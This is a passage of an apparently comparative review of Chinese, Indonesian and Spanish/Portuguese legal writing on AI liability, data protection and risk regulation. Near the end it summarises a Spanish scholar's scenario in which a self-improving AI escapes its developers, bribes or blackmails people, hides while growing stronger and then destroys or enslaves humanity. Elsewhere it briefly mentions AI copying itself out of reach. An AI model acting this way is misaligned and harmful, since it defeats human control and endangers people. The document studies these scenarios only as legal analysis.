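Weng gives energy, ethics and work the same standing as disaster. Companies would train models to save electricity and pay a higher energy tax on wasteful ones. Factories that replaced workers with robots would pay for retraining, and kindergartens would keep a minimum share of human teachers. For Weng these belong together because all of them are burdens on later generations. An article like this counts as treating loss of control as serious, but a summary that mentioned only the "Chernobyl" would misrepresent it. (Other Chinese scholars dispute the comparison of AI with nuclear technology.)

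### Rules by context and the objection to "risk anxiety"

In a 2024 article, Ding Xiaodong favors regulating AI by context of use over the EU's scheme, but would still have the state regulate providers on national security and major public safety. This leaves room for rules on catastrophic misuse, and perhaps on loss of control, if their supporters present them as matters of public safety.

Sun Xiaoxia, who heads an institute of digital law at Zhejiang University, warns in *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (孫笑俠, 2026) ("AI legislation in China: from preventing risks to seeking a fit") that "risk anxiety" could dominate Chinese legislation. Sun objects that people worry about biased algorithms, privacy, jobs and AI that one day controls humanity, and then demand early and strict regulation of everything.

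Sun's alternative starts from the Chinese word for intelligence, *zhineng* (智能), whose first character suggests judgement and whose second suggests capability. Many of today's systems are highly capable but have poor judgement. They write fluently and act fast without reliably understanding what they do. Sun adds a third element, the task, and sees danger in a mismatch among judgement, capability and task. A powerful system that can't explain itself may be acceptable in a game but not in a courtroom.

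Sun describes four stages of AI development, from weak capability and weak judgement to a combination of capability and judgement, and argues that regulation should change with each stage. Sun also wants the law to distinguish four kinds of fields. In courts and schools, human judgement comes before efficiency. In medicine, driving and the military, both capability and judgement must meet a fixed standard. Fairness comes first in finance and public administration, while efficiency may come first in media and industry, within limits set by copyright, truthfulness and labour protection.

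In one part of the argument, Sun accuses people who worry about AI of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that several events together are more likely than one of them alone. Bias, unemployment, leaks and superintelligence are less likely to all occur than any one of them is. But a regulator can prepare for all of them without believing that they will coincide, and the better reason to prepare is usually the chance that at least one will occur. If five independent risks each have a 20 percent chance of occurring, the chance that all five occur is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent, while the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

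Sun doesn't dismiss severe risk. Sun criticizes the EU's AI Act partly because rules based on fields may be too weak for highly autonomous systems whose risks cross fields. The same criticism applies to Sun's own four kinds of fields, since one general-purpose model can work in all of them. On the four levels of attention, the essay counts as mentioning loss of control without arguing against it, because Sun disputes how people reason from the danger, not whether it exists.

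### Human negligence and superintelligence

In an article on negligence, Zhou argues that because using AI always involves people, designers and manufacturers must gather information about the risks and plan reasonable measures against them. Zhou limits this duty by accepting that some risks are permissible and that people may rely on others to act properly, and wants courts to punish sparingly.

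A prosecutor could use this duty against a company that released a powerful agent without a way to stop it. But negligence law normally applies after the harm is done, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Zhou's premise also focuses on human conduct before an accident rather than on what a system might do once nobody controls it.

A report from Fudan University in Shanghai, by contrast, is about superintelligence. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026) ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), the philosopher Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰) and colleagues define it as AI that clearly surpasses people in key abilities to think and act. They ask whether humanity could keep overall control of it. They reject the usual method of identifying, measuring and then managing risks, because a superintelligence would change the people who do the measuring.

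Yang and colleagues' central term, *cunzailun fengxian* (存在论风险), is easy to mistranslate as "existential risk", but *cunzailun* is the philosophical term for ontology, the study of being. They use the term for a change in how people live and relate to machines. Human extinction would be such a change, but so would a society gradually coming to depend on AI companions. Their main case is of the second kind. An American man became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and died by suicide about two months later, and his father then sued Google. A coder therefore shouldn't count every use of the term as a reference to existential risk.

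The Fudan report proposes a contract between people and machines as a remedy. Software would monitor for ethical conflicts, suspend the action in question and leave the decision to human discussion. An "ethicist AI" would help write and apply the terms. Like the older proposals to punish robots, this works only while people still control the system. The report comes from scholars of ethics and philosophy, so it isn't evidence that lawyers have begun to address superintelligence. It observes that some legal scholars favour flexible or declaratory laws to protect innovation.

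### The weight of data, content, liability and development

Legal commentators on the planned law put less emphasis on severe risk than Weng or the Fudan group do. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years are the lawful use and exchange of data, stronger rules on filing algorithms and assessing safety, clear liability, and Chinese participation in global governance. Zhi doesn't mention tests for loss of control, though safety assessments could include them. The newspaper's original headline, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), means "Give prominence to encouraging innovation and supporting development".

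Zhong Yiming's (钟一鸣, 2026) article in a newspaper for prosecutors, *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* ("How should legislation tackle the problems of governing AI?"), begins with OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to slow the scaling of its models because of growing risks. The legal experts in the article then discuss training data, labels for AI-generated content and the liability of developers. One case concerns a company that processed facial data without the required privacy assessment, and another concerns a model that produced pictures of soldiers smoking or in revealing clothes. Liu Yanhong, now at China University of Political Science and Law, calls for governance of the whole chain "from data to algorithms to content". The experts also discuss the difficulty of regulating a technology before its dangers are clear, but they don't discuss the frontier models mentioned at the start of the article.

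Newer proposals also respond to companies' complaints. Zhejiang University published a draft AI law in October 2026. According to scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) ("Zhejiang University's draft AI law is out"), the draft protects users' rights while reducing duplicate compliance work, advance procedures and the burden on small firms. Reducing advance procedures would move away from the 2023 model law, whose permits were the strongest pre-release control over dangerous systems in either of the earlier drafts.

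The Supreme People's Court moved in a similar direction in September 2026, when it issued an opinion on how judges should decide disputes about AI, including cloned faces and voices, false output, self-driving cars and model training. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained it in China Central Television's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026) ("A yardstick for judging AI disputes"). Under the opinion, companies are liable only if they were at fault, and developers of open-source AI can be exempt, partly because they give it away and can't control what others make of it. Framework 2.0 treats open models as a risk because of that same lack of control. Shen defended the balance by saying that "not developing is the greatest *bu anquan*", or lack of safety and security. A Chinese delegate who shares this view could accept that AI *anquan* is urgent and still oppose a treaty that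 slows development.

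## Reading Indonesian: gaps in the law, liability and personal data

Chinese scholars can debate complete drafts of an AI law, while Indonesian legal writers more often argue that their country needs one, because judges have to apply statutes on electronic transactions, personal data and civil liability that parliament wrote for other purposes. The articles discussed below mainly address who is liable when AI causes harm and how to protect people's data, and they rarely mention loss of control over AI.

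### Finding and checking the articles

Garuda (Garba Rujukan Digital) is a free government portal covering Indonesian academic journals. SINTA, the government's Science and Technology Index, ranks accredited journals in six levels, with SINTA 1 at the top. A researcher can search Garuda, look up each journal's SINTA level, and sample the higher and lower levels separately. Many universities publish the articles' full texts free on their journal websites.

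The data protection law of 2022 spells the word for "protection" *pelindungan*, but many lawyers write *perlindungan*, so a search for one spelling can miss texts that use the other. Many titles also contain the English words "Artificial Intelligence", so a title search for *kecerdasan buatan* alone would miss them.

The eleven articles discussed here are selected examples, not a random sample, and some of their claims may not be independent. *Perbandingan Sistem Hukum Indonesia, China dan Singapura* (Sinae, Amrrijal and colleagues, 2026), *Kesenjangan Tata Kelola AI di Indonesia* (Iqbal, Trisiana and colleagues, 2025) and *Rekonstruksi Tanggung Jawab Hukum Penyalahgunaan Artificial Intelligence Di Indonesia* (Nugroho and Halim) all say in nearly the same words that Indonesia doesn't yet have a special law regulating AI comprehensively. This may just be a stock phrase, but its repetition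 shouldn't be counted as three separate findings.

Some of the articles are short and appear lightly edited. Iqbal and colleagues say their study uses in-depth interviews with officials, experts and companies, but the seven-page article reports none. Nugroho and Halim cite Utami, Sutrisni and Suharyanti (2025), in *Pengaturan Hukum Tanggung Jawab Pemanfaatan Artificial Intelligence Di Indonesia*, with the right title but the wrong co-authors and page numbers. An automatic citation count could treat the cited article as two.

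Errors can also hide a passage from a search. Pratiwi's *Penggunaan kecerdasan buatan dalam perkembangan hukum ketenagakerjaan di indonesia* ("The use of AI in the development of Indonesian employment law") discusses employers' liability. Where the Civil Code has *majikan* ("employer"), the article has *maapabilan*, which isn't a word. An automatic replacement probably changed *jika* ("if") to its synonym *apabila*, even inside other words.

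Dates need checking too. *Regulasi Kecerdasan Buatan (AI) dalam Perspektif Hukum Indonesia* (Putra and Putri, 2025) appears in a 2025 journal issue but cites works from 2026, so a researcher who filters by year would put it in the wrong period.

### From the normative method to a special statute

Most of these articles, including Nugroho and Halim's, start by stating their method, *yuridis normatif* (the Indonesian term for doctrinal research), and add a comparison with other jurisdictions. Martinelli, Limmartin and Patricia (2025), in *Upaya Hukum Positif Indonesia dalam Menghadapi Perkembangan Artificial Intelligence*, cite the textbook author Peter Mahmud Marzuki for the view that such research relies on the internal logic of the law and needs no empirical data. Researchers can use this method to establish whether a statute covers deepfakes, but not to find out how many people lose money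 to them.

Nugroho and Halim identify a *kekosongan hukum*, or legal vacuum. They find that the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (the ITE Law), the Personal Data Protection Law and the Criminal Code contain no definition of AI, no risk classes, no security standards for algorithms and no clear rule on who is liable for damage.

The EU's AI Act then serves as the model. Utami and colleagues compare Indonesia with the EU in a table covering legal basis, risk classes, responsible parties, sanctions, audits, human rights and urgency. The EU comes out ahead in every row, which is unsurprising because the rows largely follow the contents of its own law. The table would also miss any danger that both systems had overlooked.

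Nugroho and Halim end the article by proposing a special statute that would define AI, sort it by risk and require audits of algorithms. An independent agency would certify systems and handle complaints, and people would have to supervise important decisions. Developers and operators of high-risk AI would be liable without fault. Their examples of high risk include deepfakes, which the EU's AI Act mostly treats as a matter of transparency, so the proposal isn't simply a copy of the Act.

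### Two meanings of a legal vacuum

Martinelli and colleagues write that owners and users answer for what AI does, so there is no vacuum in accountability. They also conclude that Indonesia has a legal vacuum, which it must fill by statute because it is a civil-law country. These statements are compatible if "vacuum" means only that no statute deals specifically with AI, but not if it means that a victim has nobody to sue.

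Utami and colleagues use the legal theorist Hans Kelsen's idea that responsibility depends on a norm with a sanction. They find that Indonesia has no such norm for AI, but they still assign responsibility to the operators of electronic systems.

Indonesia has no special statute on AI, but its general rules on compensation apply to new tools without naming them. Those rules can't make a company test a system before release, keep records for an inspector or appoint someone who can switch it off. The argument that there is a legal vacuum is therefore much stronger for preventive duties, which matter most for severe risk, than for compensation.

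### Who pays under the Civil Code

Suppose a bank's AI agent makes transfers on customers' instructions and sends 50 million rupiah to the wrong account. The customer would first look to Article 1365 of the Civil Code, the general rule on unlawful acts. It requires an unlawful act, fault, a loss, and a causal link between the act and the loss. The customer can easily show the loss, but fault is harder to prove.

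Indonesian law recognises only people and legal entities such as companies as legal subjects. The agent is neither, so it can't be at fault or pay damages. The customer could argue that the bank was careless in choosing or testing the agent, but this argument would probably fail if the bank had chosen a good product and tested it well.

Writers then turn to Article 1367, which makes people liable for harm caused by those under their authority and by things under their supervision. It also makes employers liable for harm their subordinates cause at work. Pratiwi likens the AI to a worker and its owner to an employer, so the bank would pay for the agent's mistake as it would for a clerk's.

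On the usual reading, an employer is liable for a wrong that the employee committed, so the analogy fails if a program can't commit one. The bank would then have no wrong to answer for, and the customer would again face the problem with Article 1365. Pratiwi also objects that the comparison implicitly treats AI as human, because the standard Indonesian dictionary defines a worker as a person.

The rule on things avoids this difficulty. Utami and colleagues note that AI can count as a thing under supervision, and nobody has to show that a thing was at fault. The customer would still have to show who supervised it. The bank runs the agent every day, but a foreign company may have trained the underlying model and may be the only one able to change it.

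Putra and Putri call Article 1367 a pragmatic solution that fails when AI makes decisions its maker can't control or predict. Their objection is fair if supervision requires real control, but the Civil Code doesn't always require control for liability. Under Article 1368, an animal's owner is liable for the harm it does even after it has strayed or escaped. An AI system that has copied itself beyond its operator's control is more like an escaped animal than a clerk, although Article 1368 would still only provide for payment after the harm is done.

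The ITE Law may already make the bank liable to its customer. Pratiwi describes Article 21, which makes the operator of an "electronic agent" bear the legal consequences of transactions made through it. The operator is liable even when a third party's interference made the agent fail. The main exceptions are force majeure and negligence by the user. The bank would have to pay unless it could prove, for example, that the customer had entered the wrong account number. The rule covers electronic transactions, so it wouldn't help a patient whose melanoma a hospital system had missed.

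In *Krisis Akuntabilitas dalam Era Kecerdasan Buatan* ("The crisis of accountability in the age of AI"), Sianturi, Syahrasyid and Setiawan doubt that the ITE Law fits modern AI. The law's definition of an electronic agent assumes that a person operates the device, and they fear that a system acting independently could fall outside that definition. A court could hold that a company still operates an agent even when it doesn't approve each step.

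### Legal personality as a way to allocate liability

Several writers consider making AI a legal subject, mostly for practical reasons and without the long arguments about consciousness in the Chinese dispute. Pratiwi points to companies, and to rivers and forests that have legal status in other countries. She also describes a middle position, in which AI would have limited legal capacity, like a child, and a guardian would answer for it.

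Sianturi and colleagues propose "graduated" legal personality. Highly autonomous systems could own some property and make certain contracts, while people would remain responsible for critical decisions. The proposal leaves unclear who would be responsible for other decisions. If an AI with 10 million rupiah of its own caused a loss of 50 million, the victim might recover only a fifth. Pratiwi warns that badly designed rules would leave people to bear such losses.

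Putra and Putri report that most experts prefer to hold the maker or operator criminally responsible and treat the AI as an instrument. They still think a special statute is necessary, because AI fits neither of the existing categories of offender.

### Personal data and chatbots

Other writers see danger in the personal information that AI systems hold about their users. Abdullah (2024), in *Pelindungan Hak Privasi Terhadap Pengumpulan Data Pribadi oleh AI Generatif*, examines chatbots whose providers collect conversations as training data. Users often reveal more than they need to, and a model can infer sensitive facts that they never stated. For example, someone whose questions suggested a sexually transmitted infection could face discrimination if that information were exposed.

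Abdullah's frame has all four parts. The harm is an invasion of privacy, caused by data collection without a legal basis and by low public awareness of data protection. Abdullah holds the provider responsible. The remedy is to apply Article 20 of the Personal Data Protection Law, which requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal basis, such as the person's explicit consent. This argument doesn't depend on a legal vacuum, since a statute already covers the problem.

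Writers don't always agree on what that statute requires. Sianturi and colleagues believe it requires explicit consent for automated processing with significant effects. Utami and colleagues quote Article 10, which gives people a right to object to decisions based solely on such processing. If software refused someone a loan, a right to object would leave it to the borrower to complain, whereas a consent rule would have required the lender to ask before using the software.

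Enforcement is also incomplete. Utami and colleagues note that the government had not issued the detailed implementing regulation, and Sianturi and colleagues note that the data protection agency the law requires did not yet exist.

### Harms in eight recent articles

The table covers eight Indonesian-language articles from about 2025 and 2026.

| Article | Harms named | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
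| Pratiwi | Unemployment, damage by AI "workers" | Owner's liability, changes to the ITE Law |
| Martinelli and colleagues | Job losses, legal uncertainty | A special AI statute |
| Utami and colleagues | Deepfakes, phishing, data theft, paid eye scans | A statute with risk classes and sanctions |
| Iqbal and colleagues | Data misuse, biased algorithms, unequal access, dependence on foreign technology | An Indonesian AI Act, training for officials |
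| Putra and Putri | Discrimination, mass surveillance, unemployment, deepfakes, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks | A risk-based statute, an independent authority |
| Sianturi and colleagues | Deepfake bank fraud, biased job recommendations, overreliance on AI, lost skills | A statute, an independent authority, limited legal personality |
| Nugroho and Halim | Deepfakes, fraud, data breaches, disinformation, cybercrime, discrimination | Liability without fault for high-risk AI, audits, an agency |
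| Sinae and colleagues | Data misuse, cyberattacks, discrimination, deepfakes | A framework that learns from China and Singapore |

Deepfakes appear in five of the eight rows, and the writers connect them with Indonesian cases. Putra and Putri mention false material in which a finance minister seemed to promise the public gifts. They also cite an early 2025 Constitutional Court decision against AI-manipulated pictures of election candidates. Sianturi and colleagues describe criminals who used deepfake videos to pass a bank's identity check and open accounts under false identities.

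The figures for fraud are less reliable. Sianturi and colleagues put losses from AI-based fraud at 7 trillion rupiah, of which the authorities blocked 376 billion, or about 5 percent. They attribute the total to Indonesia's financial regulator but cite no document, and the total may include fraud that didn't involve AI. Nugroho and Halim give a much lower figure for deepfake fraud, hundreds of billions of rupiah.

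The Indonesian articles discuss national security mainly in terms of crime and dependence on foreign platforms. Putra and Putri call autonomous weapons and advanced cyberattacks real threats, but their only evidence is a police observation that cybercriminals in Indonesia are generally foreigners. Iqbal and colleagues worry that Indonesia could lose control over its data by relying on foreign platforms. Neither article discusses AI-assisted biological weapons or any other catastrophic misuse.

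### Searches for loss of control

Six of these articles do not use the terms *kehilangan kendali* ("loss of control"), *risiko eksistensial* ("existential risk") or "superintelligence": those by Putra and Putri, Nugroho and Halim, Martinelli and colleagues, Utami and colleagues, Sianturi and colleagues, and Iqbal and colleagues. On the four levels of attention, existential risk is absent from all six.

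Loss of control is absent from four of the six papers and harder to code in the other two. Putra and Putri discuss AI decisions that are *di luar kendali* ("beyond the control") of the maker, but only to show that liability rules might fail. A coder using a loose standard could count this as a mention. Their conclusion also refers to a "singularity" of Indonesian cyber law, which is unrelated to runaway AI.

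Sianturi and colleagues come closest to the subject, arguing that control over decisions is moving from people to algorithms, even where a person formally decides. They call the result "phantom responsibility". Their Indonesian example is a Supreme Court system that assigns cases to judges, in which an official approves each assignment but the algorithm makes the real selection. They add that people lose skills they no longer practise, and cite endoscopists who became less accurate when they had to work without AI.

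This argument is mainly about weak human oversight, since the official could still reject an assignment. It becomes one about loss of control if people eventually lose the ability to recognise mistakes. A coder could therefore record the gradual form of loss of control as "argued to be serious" and the sudden form, in which a system escapes or resists shutdown, as absent. The search would find this article if its terms included *kontrol manusia* ("human control").

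The proposed remedy is meaningful human oversight, but some of the evidence raises doubts about how well it works. Sianturi and colleagues cite a study in which people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. They also report a study of prescriptions in which participants switched from a correct prescription to an incorrect one after bad computer advice in 5.2 percent of cases. A law that only required a person to approve each decision could leave these problems in place.

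Pratiwi quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that powerful AI will be either the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. She takes it as a sign of great change, then returns to the case for recognising AI in law. This is at most a mention of severe risk.

### Risk tiers without systemic risk

Four of the six articles describe how the EU sorts AI by risk, but none of the four mentions the separate rules on systemic risk. Putra and Putri, Nugroho and Halim, and Sianturi and colleagues list the usual four tiers. Utami and colleagues list no risk, minimal, high and prohibited. Utami and colleagues also mention general-purpose models and cite the article on fines for their providers, but they don't mention the duties to test models and reduce systemic risks.

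In a footnote, Nugroho and Halim cite Articles 50 to 52 of the Act for the limited and minimal tiers. Article 50 does contain transparency duties, but Articles 51 and 52 determine which general-purpose models have systemic risk, and Nugroho and Halim do not discuss those rules.

Old sources may be part of the cause. Martinelli and colleagues and Iqbal and colleagues list the European Commission's 2021 proposal in their bibliographies, not the final Act, and the proposal did not yet include the systemic-risk rules. Searching for "systemic" is not a reliable way to find discussion of those rules, because Putra and Putri use *sistemik* for threats to national security, and Sianturi and colleagues use *sistemis* for dependence on AI.

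### The roadmap and the presidential regulations

Indonesia's government has issued several documents on AI, but the main ones don't bind companies. The National AI Strategy for 2020 to 2045 prioritizes health, bureaucratic reform, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities. A 2023 circular from the communications ministry sets out ethical principles, such as human oversight and transparency. Utami and colleagues point out that the circular makes system operators responsible for protecting the public but has no firm sanctions.

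The ministry has also prepared a roadmap for developing and regulating AI. Putra and Putri describe two presidential regulations, one on the roadmap and one on AI ethics, that were still in draft and would contain no sanctions. They warn that ethical guidance without force would be a "paper tiger". In an article accepted in June 2026, Sinae and colleagues still found no statute specific to AI. A delegation should check the government's legal database, JDIH, for a signed text before citing either regulation.

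Putra and Putri report that parliament has pressed for a special statute. Martinelli and colleagues link the delay to a fear that strict rules would hold back innovation in a country that mostly consumes foreign AI. The scholars want more binding law than the government had planned, but the duties they propose concern audits, transparency, liability and human oversight. Only a broad reading of "security standards" would cover a test of whether a frontier model resists shutdown.

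### Indonesian law in English

Two articles in English deal with similar questions. Taniady, writing from Monash University in Australia, published one of them, *AI-Induced Fatalities* (2025), in an Indonesian law journal. Its central case is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother filed a civil lawsuit, which Taniady uses to ask whether criminal law should also apply.

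A crime normally requires a wrongful act, a guilty mind and a causal link to the harm. Taniady argues that a chatbot can't have a guilty mind, so its developers or providers should be vicariously liable, meaning liable for another's act. This raises a difficulty similar to the one with Article 1367, because the chatbot has no guilty mind to attribute to them. A prosecutor would do better to show that the company itself ignored a foreseeable danger. Taniady also recommends a special category of liability for AI, compulsory risk assessments and more uniform international rules.

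Hasibuan, Rawung and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Auspices of Law*, propose making AI a "derivative" legal subject with clear limits. They would tie creators' liability to their programming choices and give creators carefully measured immunities, so that the law encourages responsible development without stopping innovation. Neither of the two English articles mentions loss of control or catastrophic risk in its abstract.

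## Reading Spanish and Portuguese: fundamental rights and civil liability

Lawyers writing in Spanish or Portuguese also ask who pays when AI causes damage. Many consider constitutional and human rights too, which can give people a claim against a biased or unexplained decision even if nobody has suffered an injury. A few discuss human extinction, among them a Spanish specialist in administrative law and a former president of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court.

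### Finding and sorting the works

Dialnet, run from the University of La Rioja, is the best starting point for Spain, and it lists book chapters as well as articles. SciELO began in Brazil and has a separate collection for each member country. Redalyc, based at a public university in Mexico, covers much of Latin America. All three databases are free. Some journals appear in more than one, so a researcher should remove duplicates before drawing a sample.

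Spain, Spanish-speaking America and Brazil need separate samples. Spanish lawyers, like Portuguese ones, work under the EU's AI Act, while Latin American lawyers interpret their own codes and often discuss bills that may never pass. The safest way to sort texts is by the legal system they discuss, because language and place of publication can both mislead. *Inteligencia artificial* (Barroso and Mello, 2024), written by two Brazilians for a Rio de Janeiro law journal, also circulates in Spanish. *Inteligencia artificial, ¿una “cosa peligrosa”?* (Vargas Tinoco, 2025) analyses Colombian law in a Chilean journal.

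*La inteligencia artificial y otros riesgos catastróficos o existenciales* (Soriano Arnanz, 2023) is a chapter in a book about asteroids, so a search limited to journals would miss it. Soriano Arnanz mostly writes *descontrol* for loss of control, or describes AI evolving *fuera de nuestro control* ("out of our control"), which an exact search for *fuera de control* doesn't match. Other useful search terms are *descontrol*, *superinteligencia* and *singularidad*.

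Nobody seems to have published a count of the topics in these law journals. The closest equivalent is a report by Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation, on the main topics at hearings about Brazil's AI bill. Witnesses respond to the bill, so their topics may differ from the journals'. The works discussed below are selected examples.

### AI as a threat to rights

One common frame presents AI as a threat to freedoms that constitutions and human rights treaties protect. The harm may be unequal treatment, surveillance, or an official decision that the person affected can't understand or contest. In *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital-rights groups, traces the harm to existing social discrimination that AI reproduces. The coalition calls for regulation that requires transparency and diversity from the design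 stage onwards.

Soriano Arnanz explains how automation can make an old bias worse. Some people in a personnel department may be prejudiced against women, but others will still hire and promote them. If one system that has learned to reject women replaces the whole department, women lose those chances. She also thinks the choice of task can be harmful. A government that uses AI to look for fraud among welfare claimants reinforces the belief that poor people cheat.

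Opaque decisions are a particular worry in courts. Barroso and Mello count more than a hundred AI projects in Brazil's justice system. They accept that AI may draft judgments if a human judge supervises, and point out that human judges can be biased too. But they suggest that a judge who departs from the AI's proposal might have to give fuller reasons. That would make it easier to agree with the AI than to disagree, and could weaken the supervision they consider essential.

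### AI as a dangerous thing

Private-law scholars more often start from the damage, and ask whether AI is a dangerous thing or its use a dangerous activity. The question draws on the doctrine of liability for created risk (*riesgo creado* in Spanish, *risco criado* in Portuguese). Under this doctrine, someone who brings a danger into society, usually for their own benefit, must pay if it causes harm, however careful they were. It developed in response to accidents involving factories, railways and cars, whose victims could rarely prove that anyone had been careless.

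Argentina's Civil and Commercial Code imposes liability for harm caused by risky things and risky activities. The owner of a risky thing is liable together with whoever uses, directs or profits from it. Official authorisation is no defence, so a company couldn't escape liability by showing that its AI had passed a government test. It could still defend itself by proving, for example, that the victim caused the accident.

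Vargas Tinoco finds that AI fits this tradition badly. Colombian lawyers distinguish things that are dangerous because of their structure from activities that are dangerous because of how people carry them out, for example with speed or force. Software has no body, though the law also recognises incorporeal things. Vargas Tinoco accepts that "thing" is legally correct but considers it too simple for something that draws its own inferences, and notes that Colombia's Civil Code now calls animals "sentient beings". The article suggests calling the most independent systems "autonomous artificial agents".

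Vargas Tinoco also observes that the EU's concept of high risk differs from the concept of danger in civil liability. Recruitment software is high-risk in the EU because it can violate people's rights, but few judges would consider it dangerous in the way dynamite is. The article's treatment of severe risk is thin. It suggests that AI could become conscious and independent of humanity, citing press reports, including one about a Google chatbot that supposedly hired a lawyer. A coder should record this as a mention at most.

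The main limit on a manufacturer's liability is the development-risk defence. Under EU product liability law, which Spain applies, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even without fault, unless nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of sale. The test includes knowledge available anywhere in the world, so a company can't plead its own ignorance. Spain doesn't allow the defence for medicines or food.

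A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It keeps the development risk defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed. But it extends the relevant period for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for instance through updates. Brazilian law is stricter on manufacturers. In 2020 the Superior Court of Justice rejected the defence in a case about a Parkinson's medicine that had made a patient gamble compulsively.

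### A driverless bus in both frames

Suppose a private company runs driverless buses for a city. The developer trained the software on very few pictures of wheelchair users, and a bus fails to recognise a woman crossing the road in a wheelchair and breaks her leg.

A rights lawyer would treat the injury as a sign that disabled people are wrongly denied use of the streets on equal terms. The city would be responsible as well as the two companies. The lawyer could ask a court to suspend the service until the developer had tested the software with wheelchair users and published the results. If someone had discovered the fault earlier, an association of disabled people might have brought the case before any accident.

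A lawyer who relied on created risk would sue the bus company for compensation. A moving bus is a standard example of a dangerous thing, so the woman would have to prove her injury and its cause, but not carelessness. In Spain, she could also claim against the developer under product liability law. The developer might plead development risk, but would probably fail, because researchers have long known that AI performs worse on groups missing from its training data. That defence would be stronger if no available test could have revealed the defect. In Brazil, the 2020 ruling would count against the developer even then.

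If the software had instead wrongly cancelled the woman's disability pension, her rights claim would be just as strong, but a judge might refuse to call the software dangerous.

Liability for created risk is attractive in cases of loss of control because a developer whose agent had copied itself out of reach couldn't defend itself by arguing that it had been careful. But no company could pay the damages for mass death. Where the development-risk defence exists, it would help the makers of the newest systems most. Published warnings would weaken that defence by showing that the danger was already known, so scholarship on loss of control could be useful in court.

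### Extinction in a book about asteroids

Soriano Arnanz teaches administrative law at the University of Valencia and mainly studies technology and fundamental rights. She describes the discrimination and privacy problems of current AI, then argues that lawyers should also prepare for AI that endangers humanity.

Some of her scenarios don't require general intelligence. Computer viruses could make chemical plants release poisons, or cut off electricity and with it food and water. Drones with facial recognition could murder the members of one population group. A world dictatorship could use AI to watch everyone, though she thinks this unlikely because social media can already influence people more quietly. In these cases the cause is a human decision or mistake. She also describes a scenario that combines the two: someone orders drones to kill a particular group, and an error extends the order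 to all of humanity.

Her other scenarios involve superintelligence, and depend on a distinction between learning and self-improvement. Existing programs adjust their parameters as they learn. A self-improving system would be able to change its own design and become something different. From there she describes a sequence:

1. In a controlled environment, a "seed" AI starts to create better versions of itself.
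2. It gets out, because its developers release it, because it reaches the internet by itself, or because it bribes or blackmails someone.
3. It hides while it improves further and acquires the means to reach its goal.
4. It destroys or enslaves people if that helps.

Even without hating people, the system might attack them because they could control it, build a rival or use materials it needs. She uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible, which turns everything into paper clips and wipes out life in the process. She adds that rapid self-improvement would leave people little time to respond. One system might get so far ahead that nothing could challenge it, though it might then govern kindly. Several equally strong systems could destroy humanity while fighting each other.

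Every work she cites for these scenarios is in English. The chapter is good evidence that a Spanish legal scholar takes the argument seriously, but it adds no new support for it. She gives no probabilities or experiments to support the sequence.

The comparison with other crises is more original. Like pollution, AI can harm people who never agreed to it, which justifies public limits on private companies. Polluting companies played down climate change for years, and people find it hard to believe in a danger that grows slowly. She also applies the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource because each thinks only of their own use. This fits less well, since using AI doesn't use it up, but she also describes a race between developers who each pursue their own interest, which is plausible without it. She takes a lesson about reputation from asteroids. People who wanted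 to fund planetary defence were once mocked because a collision was so improbable, and governments funded it only later.

Her legal lessons concern who does the checking. Data protection law relies heavily on consent and so leaves people to protect themselves. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the version she discusses, mostly let developers check their own compliance. She considers both approaches risky if AI can get out of control. Environmental law offers two alternatives:

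- Impact assessments before a project begins, which EU data protection law has already copied.
- "Best available techniques", a standard that requires companies to match the best methods practicable in their industry. She had earlier proposed it for preventing discrimination by AI.

Neither is designed for superintelligence. An assessment before release would come too late if a system escaped from the laboratory, and the best available method of shutting down an AI might not be good enough. She proposes no specific rule for the later stages of her sequence.

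Soriano Arnanz argues that loss of control over AI is serious. She warns against letting large technology companies persuade society to underestimate the danger. She doesn't want to stop AI, and she describes how it could track asteroids, plan evacuations and manage electricity grids. She also notes that training GPT-3 took 700,000 litres of drinking water.

### The case against "prophets of the apocalypse"

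López Blanco (2024) takes the opposite view in *Manual de supervivencia a la Inteligencia Artificial*, an essay in *Letras Libres*, a magazine published in Mexico and Spain. The essay offers ten rules for keeping calm about AI. One is not to believe the "prophets of the apocalypse", because their predictions rest on conjecture rather than real data or existing applications. López Blanco says readers who worry about extinction should think about climate change, nuclear weapons or a meteorite instead.

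The meteorite is an awkward example because sceptics once dismissed that danger too. Requiring data from existing applications would also rule out warnings about any disaster that has never happened. Still, the objection has some force against Soriano Arnanz, whose account of escape and conquest is a series of possibilities.

López Blanco also argues that AI could hardly destroy civilisation because it will never create something from nothing, hold opinions, feel emotions or think abstractly. Later models have made the claims about creation and abstract thought outdated. The claim about emotions may be true, but a lack of emotion is no more reassuring than the lack of consciousness that Ye stressed in the Chinese dispute over robots.

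He takes other risks seriously, including fraud, defamation, invasion of privacy and autonomous weapons, and he approves of the EU's risk tiers. A coder should mark the essay as arguing against existential risk and record these harms separately.

López Blanco doesn't mention the earlier chapter, so the two texts aren't a direct exchange. A year later, the Spanish government's foresight office, the Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia, came close to his position. The prologue to its *HispanIA 2040* (2025) states that artificial general intelligence doesn't yet exist and that "something" won't become "someone" in the next few decades. The second claim is about personhood, but an AI system wouldn't need to be a person for humans to lose control of it.

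### Catastrophic risk as a policy programme

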